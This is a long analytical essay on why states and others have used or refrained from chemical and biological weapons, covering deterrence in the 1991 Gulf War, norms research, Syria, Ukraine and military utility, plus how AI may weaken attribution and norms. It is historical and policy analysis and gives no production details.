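The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known case in which nuclear threats may have deterred a chemical or biological attack. Iraq had already gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population. According to Sagan, a special Iraqi missile unit held 25 warheads filled with botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin (a poison from moulds), and another 50 with chemical agents. Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the war, but none carried these warheads.

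President George Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter of 9 January 1991 that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or backed terrorism against the coalition. James Baker, the secretary of state, told Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well as liberate Kuwait, and would hold those responsible to account. Baker also deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons, although Bush had ruled this out at a meeting in December 1990.

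Several Iraqis later said the bluff had worked. The head of military intelligence, Wafic al-Samarrai, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would certainly answer with nuclear weapons. In 1995, when UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit it had built biological warheads, senior officials also said the American warning was why Iraq had not fired them.

Sagan doubts this testimony. By 1995 Iraq wanted sympathy as the victim of Western nuclear threats. Saddam also needed a respectable explanation to give Iraqi commanders, and saving the country from a nuclear attack sounded better than saving the regime. Iraq also set fire to Kuwait's oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, although Bush's letter had warned against both in the same terms as the use of chemical weapons.

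Baker explicitly threatened overthrow only over chemical and biological weapons, which may help explain why Iraq crossed the other two lines but not that one. This pattern would fit a ruler who cared most about staying in power, but it would also fit doubt that the warheads would work, or fear of Israel. Richard Cheney, the US defence secretary, mentioned on television that Israel might retaliate in an "unconventional" way. Sagan concludes that we do not know what effect the nuclear threats had, if any.

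Iraq had used these weapons against weaker enemies. Its leaders plainly had no moral objection to them, so something about this enemy or this war held them back. Fear of some kind of retaliation may well be the reason, but the evidence doesn't show that the nuclear part of the threat deterred them.

Saddam had probably not ruled out all use of chemical and biological weapons. In April 1990 he told visiting American senators that air and missile commanders had standing instructions to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and no order came from above. Iraqi authorities later claimed that the special missile unit had authority to launch if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad, and UN inspectors found some evidence that crews had fitted biological warheads to a few missiles.

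If these orders existed, an Iraqi officer in the field could have acted on them after mistaking a conventional explosion for a nuclear one. On 28 January American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so big that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Ten days later a British commando reportedly saw a very large conventional bomb go off and announced on an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait."

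### The commitment trap

After the war, American officials kept their nuclear threats deliberately vague, a policy they called calculated ambiguity. Supporters argued that the threats deterred rogue states without encouraging nuclear proliferation. Opponents thought that nobody would believe the threats and that making them would encourage other countries to want nuclear weapons. Sagan thinks each side was half right, and that both missed that the threats also made the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons itself.

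An adversary can judge most of what makes a threat believable beforehand, including the interests at stake, the danger of counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation and the legitimacy of the response. A speech in a crisis changes none of these much, because everyone knows that leaders have reasons to bluff. But once a president has made the threat, failing to act on it damages the president's reputation at home and the country's abroad. The threat deters because it puts the president under this pressure to retaliate, and the pressure remains if the attack comes anyway, which Sagan calls the commitment trap.

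A nuclear threat can make a biological attack less likely but nuclear use more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of launching a biological attack in a crisis, and that the United States has a 2 per cent chance of responding to an attack with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 40 per cent, the chance of nuclear use rises tenfold, to 2 per cent. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be. It would eliminate the risk of nuclear retaliation only if it always prevented an attack.

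No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Sagan's main evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned vaguely that Soviet missiles in Cuba would have serious consequences. When the missiles turned up in October, Kennedy felt obliged by his warning to act, and said that "last month I should have said that we don't care." The warning also came too late to deter Moscow, which had already decided to send the missiles.

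Presidents do not always carry out their threats. President Obama called chemical weapons a "red line" in Syria but did not strike when they were used in 2013, which somewhat damaged American credibility. But that threat did not involve nuclear weapons, and it concerned attacks on another country's civilians. A president might feel more bound to retaliate after an attack on American troops.

Bush's advisers revealed in their memoirs that the 1991 nuclear threat had been empty, so a future president who wants an enemy to believe a similar threat will have to make it more explicit, and therefore more binding. Nuclear threats may even make chemical and biological attacks more likely by accident, because a ruler who expects a nuclear strike on the capital has reason to give field commanders the authority to launch, as Saddam apparently did.

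Sagan's remedy is to threaten overwhelming conventional retaliation without explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons. He admits this would give up some deterrence, but a president would actually be willing to carry out this threat.

### Victims who cannot reply

Most governments that used these weapons after 1918 chose victims who could not retaliate in kind. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, lists Spain in Morocco, Italy in Ethiopia and Egypt in Yemen, among others, and sees the same pattern in Syria. Nazi Germany also followed this pattern in the Second World War, when it gassed prisoners but not Allied soldiers.

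Rhodesia shows how little deterrence a government may face. Its white-minority regime, which had broken away from Britain in 1965 and was under international sanctions, was losing ground to a growing guerrilla movement in the mid-1970s. Portugal had stopped supporting it after the 1974 coup in Lisbon, and South African help had become unreliable. A small, secret group of relative novices with basic equipment then made chemical and biological agents for use against the guerrillas in their camps and among their supporters in the villages. If the Rhodesian sources are credible, these agents at times killed and injured more guerrillas than the regular army did.

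Every term in the inequality favoured an attack. The guerrillas had no comparable weapon. They tried to publicise the attacks, but Western diplomats, intelligence services and journalists did not report them, so the chance of identification was low. Rhodesia was already under sanctions, so other governments had few penalties left short of war. The regime also believed it was fighting for its existence. Cross found no evidence that the Rhodesian authorities even discussed how other countries might react.

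Cross concludes that regimes fighting for survival have little hesitation about using these weapons, and that a credible threat of military action is probably the only effective way to stop them. The Rhodesian case is not enough to support the second claim. Nobody threatened Rhodesia over its programme, so the case cannot show whether a threat would have worked. Germany in 1945 is an exception to the first claim.

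Iraq suggests a reason why desperate rulers differ. In 1991 Saddam could expect to survive if he didn't use his chemical and biological weapons, because the coalition's declared aim was only to liberate Kuwait. The threat of overthrow deters a ruler only while he can still avoid it. If the enemy is going to march on the capital in any case, its main threat no longer gives him a reason to hold back.

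### Poisonings that a state can deny

Assassination with a nerve agent is another way to get around deterrence, because the attacker can deny responsibility and the harm may be too small to provoke serious retaliation. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. In 2018 Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in the English city of Salisbury with one of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman later died after coming into contact with the poison. North Korea and Russia both denied responsibility.

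Few governments believed Russia's denials. Britain blamed Russia within about a week, and more than 20 countries expelled well over 100 Russian diplomats. Yet in 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was poisoned with another Novichok agent. Despite the quick attribution and joint response, the consequences were evidently not severe enough to deter Moscow.

Sagan anticipated this sort of failure when he described an enemy who keeps an attack small enough to avoid the threatened response. A government planning mass murder could not count on the same leniency, so these cases are better evidence about small attacks than about catastrophic ones. They do show that the risk of being found out is a weak deterrent when the consequences are minor.

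### Attribution when many more people are capable

The poisonings were easier to attribute because few laboratories in the world could have produced the agent used. AI could make attribution harder, because identifying an agent narrows down the suspects much less if thousands of people could have made it. The Belfer Center at Harvard says capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to new actors, partly through AI.

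Investigators need stronger evidence to identify an attacker when more actors could have made the agent. Suppose three actors could have made it and investigators suspect them equally. They then find a forensic clue that is 100 times more likely if one particular suspect did it than if either of the others did, so they can be 98 per cent sure of that suspect. If they had equally suspected 300 actors, the same clue would leave them only 25 per cent sure, which is not enough for any sensible government to go to war. They would need a clue 100 times stronger to be about 97 per cent sure.

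Biological weapons were hard to attribute even before AI. DiEuliis and Giordano note in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that a state can hide their development inside legitimate science and that their effects may be delayed or ambiguous. An attacker might hope that the victim will mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Sagan also worried that an attacker might frame someone else, as Iran or Iraq could have done to provoke an American attack on the other. Framing is easier when more countries could plausibly be guilty.

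CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that AI can also help with detection and attribution. It found that the technology for a strong defence was largely available but that nobody had yet built it into a working system. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats attribution as a means of deterrence, and has a chapter on the American government's capabilities and the gaps in them.

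AI companies' records could also become evidence. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic noticed the requests anyway, but it would have no record of someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

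Laboratory evidence is only part of an investigation. British police traced the Salisbury suspects through security cameras and travel records, and those methods would work just as well if the poison were common. Losing laboratory evidence would matter most in an attack that left no such trail, such as the release of a contagious agent that nobody noticed for weeks.

Even perfect attribution would not deter everyone. In August 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the analysts divided possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and biology. They found that governments and companies may be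 able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly cannot block a state programme and have to deter it instead. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

The report also counts readiness for an outbreak as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Unlike the threat of retaliation, readiness can deter attackers even if nobody can find them, because they have less to gain if vaccines and treatments would quickly contain the outbreak. It could therefore discourage attackers who don't care about punishment, provided they want the attack to succeed and know about the defences.

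The division between deterring states and blocking individuals fits the history fairly well, but states have been deterred mainly by enemies who could hurt them, and a government fighting a weak insurgency may have nobody to fear. This gap in deterrence is smaller at the scale RAND considers, because a pandemic that severe would reach countries with powerful armed forces wherever it started. A government could still be tempted to start one if it thought those countries would never trace its source.

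## Norms against use

Governments have also held back against enemies who could not reply in kind, which fear of retaliation does not explain. Besides the examples already given, Price and Tannenwald cite the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The list is open to dispute, since Poor Toulabi counts American conduct in Vietnam as chemical use, but it is too long to dismiss. Price and Tannenwald argue that most governments have come to see these weapons as illegitimate, whatever the military gain.

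### How a norm restrains

A norm against a weapon is most effective when nobody even proposes using it. Price and Tannenwald compare the chemical and nuclear taboos, and their best example is the nuclear taboo during the 1991 Gulf War. A small nuclear weapon might have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to reply with. A senior American official reportedly said of the option, "We just don't do things like that."

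A norm can also restrain leaders who don't share it. When Eisenhower became president in 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any other weapons. When they discussed how to end the Korean War that spring, public opposition to nuclear use seems to have worried them more than any material obstacle. They thought the public was wrong, but they still had to take its disapproval into account.

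Some of that disapproval may be insincere. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2021) measured this with list experiments, which let people reveal an unpopular opinion without stating it. One group of respondents sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same statements plus one about using chemical weapons. For example, if the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 per cent of people would support use. If only 18 per cent admitted this when asked directly, the other 12 per cent would be hiding their view. In the three real experiments, the hidden share was between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans. These people still make it politically harder to use gas as long as they claim to oppose it in public.

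The slowest effect of norms is on what armies prepare for. Histories of the Second World War usually explain the absence of gas warfare by mutual threats, general revulsion reinforced by the Geneva Protocol, and armed forces that were not ready for it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the revulsion helped keep the forces unready. Officers often resist new weapons at first, but they rarely avoid them permanently. Legro attributes the neglect of gas to military culture. Price and Tannenwald reply that the stigma made this neglect decisive, because without it governments would have pushed their armies to adopt gas, as they did with other unfamiliar weapons.

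### Why gas became different

Price and Tannenwald think that deterrence theory leaves out a step, because fear of retaliation did not stop countries from breaking the wartime limits on bombing and submarine warfare. In their view, people had to see gas as a special kind of weapon before fear of it could restrain anyone more than fear of firebombing did.

They trace this to a series of accidents. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments in Britain and the United States wildly exaggerated what gas could do, hoping to win protective tariffs and keep their budgets. The campaign instead frightened the public into wanting a ban.

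At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. The resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Delegates accepted both bans partly because they believed each only repeated an earlier one.

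Governments' excuses for using gas changed over the century. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Senator David Reed said much the same when the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, complaining that the treaty would force Americans to shoot and bayonet enemies they could have blinded for an hour. Iraq made no such argument in the 1980s. It did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then said it supported the general rule against using gas but had a right to defend its territory. This shows that Iraq's leaders expected other people to think gas was wrong, but not that they thought so themselves.

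Price and Tannenwald dispute the sceptics' claim that governments gave up gas because it was not much use, arguing that soldiers never agreed on this. American wartime tests found that gas would work against Japanese troops in caves, and even the most cautious assessments accepted the result. The United States also led the efforts to ban gas between the wars, although its officials recognised that this meant giving up a material advantage. Officers formed their views of gas after decades in which the stigma had discouraged investment in it.

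The theory is hard to test because, if a norm lies behind the fear of retaliation, the lack of preparation and the preference for other weapons, evidence for any of these explanations also counts as evidence for the norm. Price and Tannenwald partly accept this. They call the taboo a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use but decline to put a percentage on its contribution, because they don't think its effects can be separated from those of the other factors. The history of the negotiations is better evidence for their view, since it shows that people singled out gas for reasons that had little to do with its performance as a weapon.

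### A statistical test of norms against deterrence

Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar (2019) attempted the separation that Price and Tannenwald had rejected. As mentioned earlier, they mistook 222 pairs of warring states for 222 cases of chemical use in their test. They split each war in Morrow and Jo's data into years, so Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1984 and in 1985 counts as two observations.

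They measured the strength of the norm in two ways, both using the record of the Geneva Protocol, and warned that both measures were experimental. They compared these with data on military and industrial power, alliances, chemical weapons programmes, the ability to build nuclear weapons, and whether both states were democracies. Many such measures overlap, so they used factor analysis to combine related ones into a smaller number of indices.

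The model is a logistic regression. In simplified form it is:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × norm + β₂ × deterrence + β₃ × other factors**

Here p is the chance that one state uses chemical weapons against the other in a given year, and each β measures how much a factor raises or lowers the odds. A negative β₁ would mean that use becomes less likely as the norm gets stronger.

The ordinary method of estimating these numbers failed because no democracy in the data used gas against another, which makes the best-fitting coefficient for a pair of democracies minus infinity. Kovačević and colleagues used Firth's method, which adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In the simplest case, the penalty amounts to adding half a use and half a non-use to the data. If ten pairs produced no uses, the estimated chance would be 0.5/11, or about 4.5 per cent, instead of zero.

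One study concluded that norms explain better than deterrence why states with a chemical weapons capability don't use it. Allison and Herzog object that the study's model leaves out military utility. In effect, it assumes that any state with chemical weapons would use them unless fear or a taboo prevented it, but a fast-moving modern army may have better weapons. The data also stop in 1990, just before the Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical weapons and did not use them.

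This omission is serious because 18 of the 23 pairs with confirmed chemical use come from the First World War, before the Geneva Protocol existed. Over the following decades, the Protocol gained members while gas masks and motor vehicles spread. If gas became less useful as the norm became stronger, a regression that includes only the norm will attribute both effects to the norm. Splitting the wars into years does not help much, because a government that used gas in 1916 was likely to use it again in 1917.

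The result is therefore weak evidence that the norm mattered more than deterrence. It also doesn't show that the norm was unimportant, and Allison and Herzog don't claim this. They think the causes differ from case to case. Both sides want detailed case studies and data on civil wars, which the regression excluded and where most recent chemical attacks have taken place.

### A separate taboo on biological weapons

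Bentley argues in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023) that the taboo against biological weapons has its own sources, although scholars have often treated it as part of the chemical taboo. People find disease disgusting and feel violated by deliberate infection. They can run from a gunman or a burning building, but not from an infection inside their own bodies. Contagion also makes biological weapons seem indiscriminate, although Bentley concedes that anthrax does not spread between people and that landmines are indiscriminate too.

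The Biological Weapons Convention put this revulsion into law by calling the use of disease as a weapon "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". James Leonard, who negotiated it for the United States, said that American approval would get the taboo "on the books". When the Soviet Union's huge secret programme came to light in the early 1990s, the United States did not restart its own. Bentley takes this as a sign that the norm was strong, since a weak one might have collapsed once such a large violation became known. But the United States had already decided that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, so it had little reason to restart its programme even without a taboo.

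Bentley also argues that COVID-19 made the taboo much stronger by showing people what a biological attack might look like. Much of the evidence comes from official strategies, such as the American and British ones of 2022 and 2023, which promise to support international norms. Governments can easily make such promises. The pandemic may have had the opposite effect on people who want to cause mass death, because it showed them how vulnerable societies are. In March 2020 the FBI warned that white supremacists were encouraging one another to spread the virus to Jews and police officers.

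Phillip McCauley and Rodger Payne go further in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (2010), arguing that the taboo undermines sound arms control. A government that relies on the taboo may see less need for inspections, and people may be reluctant to assess the dangers of weapons they regard as unthinkable. The convention is an example. Leonard himself called it a "gentleman's agreement", and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

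The convention's history only partly supports this criticism. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site inspection of chemical or biological weapons, so Cold War politics is enough to explain why the convention has no inspections. The chemical taboo did not prevent governments from agreeing to strict inspections in 1993. McCauley and Payne's warning applies better to what came afterwards. A government that treats the taboo as a substitute for inspections will learn about violations late, because disgust at a weapon does not reveal who is secretly making it.

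### A norm that protects some people more than others

The chemical norm began as a rule among states that considered themselves civilised. The Hague declaration applied only in wars between its signatories, and Italy defended its gas attacks in the 1930s by claiming that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, reversed this argument in 1988 when he excused Iraq's use of gas by telling an interviewer, "You are living on a civilized continent."

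*Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) argues that the old division persists in how governments respond to chemical attacks. European powers knew that Spain was using mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s and said nothing. The United States knew about Egypt's chemical attacks in Yemen in the 1960s but offered only low-key criticism through its arms control agency, partly because it was using herbicides in Vietnam. In the 1980s the UN Security Council asked both Iran and Iraq to observe the Geneva Protocol, although Iraq was by far the heavier user of chemical weapons.

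Their main modern comparison is between Salisbury and Darfur. The poisoning of the Skripals in Salisbury led to the expulsion of Russian diplomats and a prompt OPCW inquiry. When Amnesty International accused Sudan in 2016 of gassing civilians in Darfur, no international investigation followed, and Sudan later joined the OPCW's executive council.

The pattern is real, but these two cases differ in more than the victims' identity. Horschig and Tezcür acknowledge that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence. Salisbury was also an attack by one state on another's territory, which governments tend to punish more readily than violence inside a country. Horschig and Tezcür say that the response to Navalny's poisoning was limited to words, but the European Union sanctioned six Russians and a research institute over it in October 2020. For a government deciding whether to use gas, the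 cause of the unequal response matters less than being able to predict it. If the government expects others to stay silent after an attack on its own villagers, the norm does little to deter it.

### Syria

Syria is the recent case that is hardest to reconcile with a norm against using chemical weapons. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams had removed from the country by mid-2014.

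American threats failed to prevent Syria's chemical attacks but then succeeded in getting it to join the treaty, and Abukins reports that the political scientist Jeff Knopf and two co-authors wrote a book about why. Political scientists usually expect deterring a government to be easier than making it reverse course, because a leader who reverses course visibly gives in. The norm may have helped bring Syria into the treaty. Russia, Syria's protector, could support chemical disarmament without abandoning its ally, because nearly every government had already accepted the same obligation.

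Syria's disarmament was incomplete. More than five years later, Syrian officials and OPCW staff met in Beirut, still trying to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in the original declaration, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute for peace research. Attacks also continued, many with chlorine, which has too many civilian uses to remove from a country. Investigators repeatedly confirmed use by government forces and some attacks by armed groups, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*.

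In 2020 a new OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) notes that OPCW staff had never formally accused a member state of such a violation. The OPCW's executive council backed further action by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions.

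Chapman, Elbahtimy and Martin (2018), whose work Kosal (2019) reviews in *Article Review 114*, examined the tactical and strategic value of the Syrian government's gas attacks and found little military benefit. This is mildly reassuring for forecasts, because other governments have less reason to copy a weapon that achieved little. It is much less reassuring about the norm, because a government that kept using gas for years for a small gain must have expected an even smaller political penalty. Or Syria's leaders may have valued something the analysts did not count as a military gain, such as terrorising civilians into leaving a rebel town.

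A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that a norm's strength can be judged by how other countries react to a violation, as well as by whether countries obey it. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhun, and Britain and France joined it in larger strikes a year later. None of the three had attacked the Syrian government over its use of conventional bombs and artillery, which killed far more people. The OPCW's members also gave the organisation a new power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

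The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) cites Syria and the poisonings by Russia and North Korea as evidence that the norm is eroding and has been inconsistently enforced. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* likewise concludes that some governments and groups have become more willing to use or acquire chemical weapons. Erosion may be the wrong word for Syria, because it implies that the norm once protected people in civil wars. Britain, Spain, Egypt and Iraq had all used gas against rebels or in other countries' civil wars long before. Syria's attacks were new mainly because the government kept using chemical weapons after joining a treaty that banned them outright.

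### Accusations in Ukraine and Sudan

The war in Ukraine is a more direct challenge to the norm, because gas had almost disappeared from wars between states. The early evidence was poor. *Why deterring Russian use of chemical weapons is a challenge* (Notte, 2022) discussed unverified reports of an unknown chemical in the besieged city of Mariupol. Stronger evidence came later. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. OPCW laboratories then found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, though the organisation did not say who had used it.

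In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russian troops were increasingly using chemical weapons, including chloropicrin, to drive soldiers out of cover. By then Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 incidents, and the Dutch linked at least three deaths directly to them. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons itself.

By these numbers, each incident directly killed very few people, which helps explain how the attacks became so common without a major international response. Police may legally use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The rule is strict partly because soldiers exposed to gas can't easily tell whether it is lethal, and retaliating by mistake could cause a serious escalation. In the First World War, armies used tear gas before they used chlorine. Russia is not known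 to have used nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, so the prohibition seems to be weakening for less lethal agents while holding for the deadliest. Fear of a Western military response could explain Russia's restraint just as well as the norm could.

In May 2025 the United States also concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its civil war, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied it, and the United States published little of its evidence. The response was firmer than the silence over Darfur in 2016, but sanctions add little to the problems of a government already fighting for survival.

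### AI and people outside the norm

The restraints described above mostly operate through institutions. A president worries about voters and allies, a general has no troops trained to use gas, and officials learn which proposals would end their careers. A person who has a grievance and access to an AI system faces none of these constraints. Bentley notes that breaking accepted norms may be part of what terrorists want. People who oppose these weapons only because others expect it may also behave differently in private. However, saying in a survey that one's government should use gas is very different from wanting to use it oneself.

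Individuals grow up with the same disgust at chemical and biological weapons as everyone else, which may be a large part of why so few try to use them. This disgust also makes accomplices hard to find. If a project needs five specialists and each has an even chance of agreeing to help, the chance that all five agree is about 3 per cent. If AI can do the work of four of them, only one has to agree, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Recruiters would look for people likely to agree, so the real difference would be smaller, but any tool that replaces human experts also removes people who might have refused or called the police.

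Governments have good reason to defend the norm against using weapons that AI makes widely available. Duck of Minerva quotes the scholar Ward Thomas, who argues that powerful states are more likely to restrict weapons that narrow the gap between strong and weak. A cheap means of mass killing would narrow that gap. Governments' support for the norm would help produce stricter laws and closer cooperation between police forces, which may affect people whom the norm itself does not influence.

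The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers organisms and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so neither has a legal loophole for agents designed by AI. But the chemical treaty's lists of named chemicals determine much of what companies must declare and inspectors check. Russia's Novichok agents were not on these lists when the Skripals were poisoned, though using one to kill someone was already illegal. The treaty's members added them in a change that took effect in 2020, which *Updating the CWC* discusses (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). Inspectors can't routinely look for a chemical that nobody has told them about, and software can propose new molecules much faster than governments can amend a list. *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* likewise describes innovation in the chemical industry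 as a problem for maintaining the norm (Forman and Kelle, 2022).

A new weapon might also lack the features that people find repugnant. Bentley considers whether more precise biological weapons could weaken the taboo, but thinks this view is pessimistic because the public is so resistant to genetic engineering. Senator Reed's argument that gas was more humane than bayonets would be easier to revive for an agent that only incapacitated its victims or affected only chosen targets. But the nuclear taboo has extended to weapons small enough to spare most civilians, and even to proposals for generating electricity with tiny underground explosions, so people who reject a whole category may not make exceptions for its milder members.

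Price and Tannenwald think the most important reason gas became so stigmatised may be that governments banned it before modern chemical weapons existed. The general bans on agents meant for hostile purposes likewise already cover agents that AI has yet to discover. However, the Hague ban of 1899 took decades to gain much force, and the largest gas war in history began 16 years after it.

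## Doubts about military utility

Gas gave the armies of the First World War little military advantage. By the usual estimates it injured or killed about 1.3 million people, but only about 90,000 of them died, roughly one per cent of the war's military dead, and it never broke the stalemate on the Western Front. Most governments that later had chemical or biological weapons didn't use them, and one explanation is that other weapons worked better.

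On this view a commander compares gas with whatever else is available, and uses it only if

**U(gas) − U(best alternative) > P**

Here U is how far each weapon advances the user's aims, and P is the penalty for breaking the ban, including sanctions, lost allies and retaliation. Two armies with the same weapon and the same P can decide differently. Suppose a well-equipped army rates gas at 9 and its artillery and aircraft at 10. It has no reason to use gas even if P is zero. A poorly equipped army might also rate gas at 9 but its alternatives at only 4, so it will use gas unless P is at least 5.

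### Why modern armies lost interest in gas

Gas works best against people who are crowded together, cannot leave and have no protection. Soldiers in the trenches were crowded together and could not leave, and for a short time in 1915 they had no protection either. Once they had good masks, an attacker needed thousands of shells to cause many casualties, and the result still depended on the weather.

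Mobile armies are much worse targets for gas. Their units spread out, hide and keep moving, so they may have left before the gas arrives, and they can often drive around contaminated ground. The attacker's own troops also have to cross or avoid that ground, which is a serious drawback for an army that relies on speed.

The historian Bret Devereaux turns these points into a general theory in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a March 2020 essay on his blog ACOUP. He borrows the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting, in which small units survive by using cover and concealment and attack by moving faster than the enemy can react. This takes expensive equipment, thorough training and junior officers who can make their own decisions. Many dictators won't allow officers that independence because they fear coups. Armies that can't fight this way, which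 Devereaux calls static armies, tend to dig in and conduct sieges.

A modern army can protect its soldiers against gas with masks and suits, which Devereaux estimates cost about $500 per soldier, less than a rifle. No wearable armour will stop a one-ton bomb, so a ton of high explosive does more damage to such an army than a ton of gas. A modern army could use gas effectively against a static one, but it can already win without it. In the 1991 Gulf War, by Devereaux's figures, the coalition killed more than 25,000 Iraqi soldiers and had 292 deaths. Gas is therefore mainly useful in wars between static armies and in attacks on civilians.

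Devereaux's best evidence comes from comparing treaties. The United States, Russia and India have refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but all three joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed the stockpiles they declared. The same pattern appeared again in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia but stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments seem much more willing to give up weapons they don't expect to need.

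Devereaux concludes that "morality was never at issue", but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. A strong taboo on gas and a weak one on landmines would produce the same pattern. The chemical treaty also has inspectors, so its members can be more confident that their rivals have disarmed too.

Gas can also be useful to a modern army. An American government review in 1969 found that firing tear gas along with lethal weapons in Vietnam had made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. Devereaux deliberately excludes non-lethal agents, but the evidence from Ukraine is harder to dismiss. When a reader asked why neither side was using gas on such a static front, Devereaux replied that both armies still relied on cover, concealment and firepower, and that gas would barely change the balance. Russia's reported use of tear gas and chloropicrin to drive soldiers out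 of cover suggests otherwise. The essay's original point about static fronts explains Ukraine better than his reply does.

### Why biological weapons suit almost no battlefield aim

An infection takes days to make anyone ill, so soldiers infected in the morning can still fight in the afternoon. The attacker also doesn't know how many will fall ill or when. Biological weapons are therefore little help to a general who wants to stop an advance, take a hill or silence an artillery battery, because each of these requires an effect at a known time and place.

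Retaliation with these weapons is also slow. The victim must notice the attack, prepare a response and wait for it to take effect, and by then the military situation may have changed. The weapons also make a poor deterrent, because a government can't easily demonstrate a secret weapon whose effects are hard to predict.

Delay matters less, or even helps, when the aim is one of the remaining ones, which are killing a city's population, ruining a harvest, sabotage and assassination. A poisoner or saboteur may want several days to get away. The record of use after 1945 fits this pattern, since it consists mostly of small covert attacks.

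### Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on the Kurds

The Iran–Iraq War met the conditions for effective gas attacks unusually well. Iraq invaded in September 1980, hoping to win quickly with tanks and aircraft. The offensive stalled, and by the summer of 1982 Iran had pushed the invaders back to the border. Both sides then dug in behind trenches and barbed wire. Iran attacked with masses of lightly trained infantry, including many teenagers, and its units sometimes didn't have enough rifles, let alone gas masks.

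Iraq began using mustard gas on a significant scale in 1983, when its main problem was stopping these attacks. The timing fits the theory, although Iraq had only just acquired the weapons and could hardly have used them much earlier. Iraq later said it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets during the war, almost two-thirds of them in the last 18 months. By then it was also using gas to support its own offensives. In April 1988 it recaptured the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years, in less than two days.

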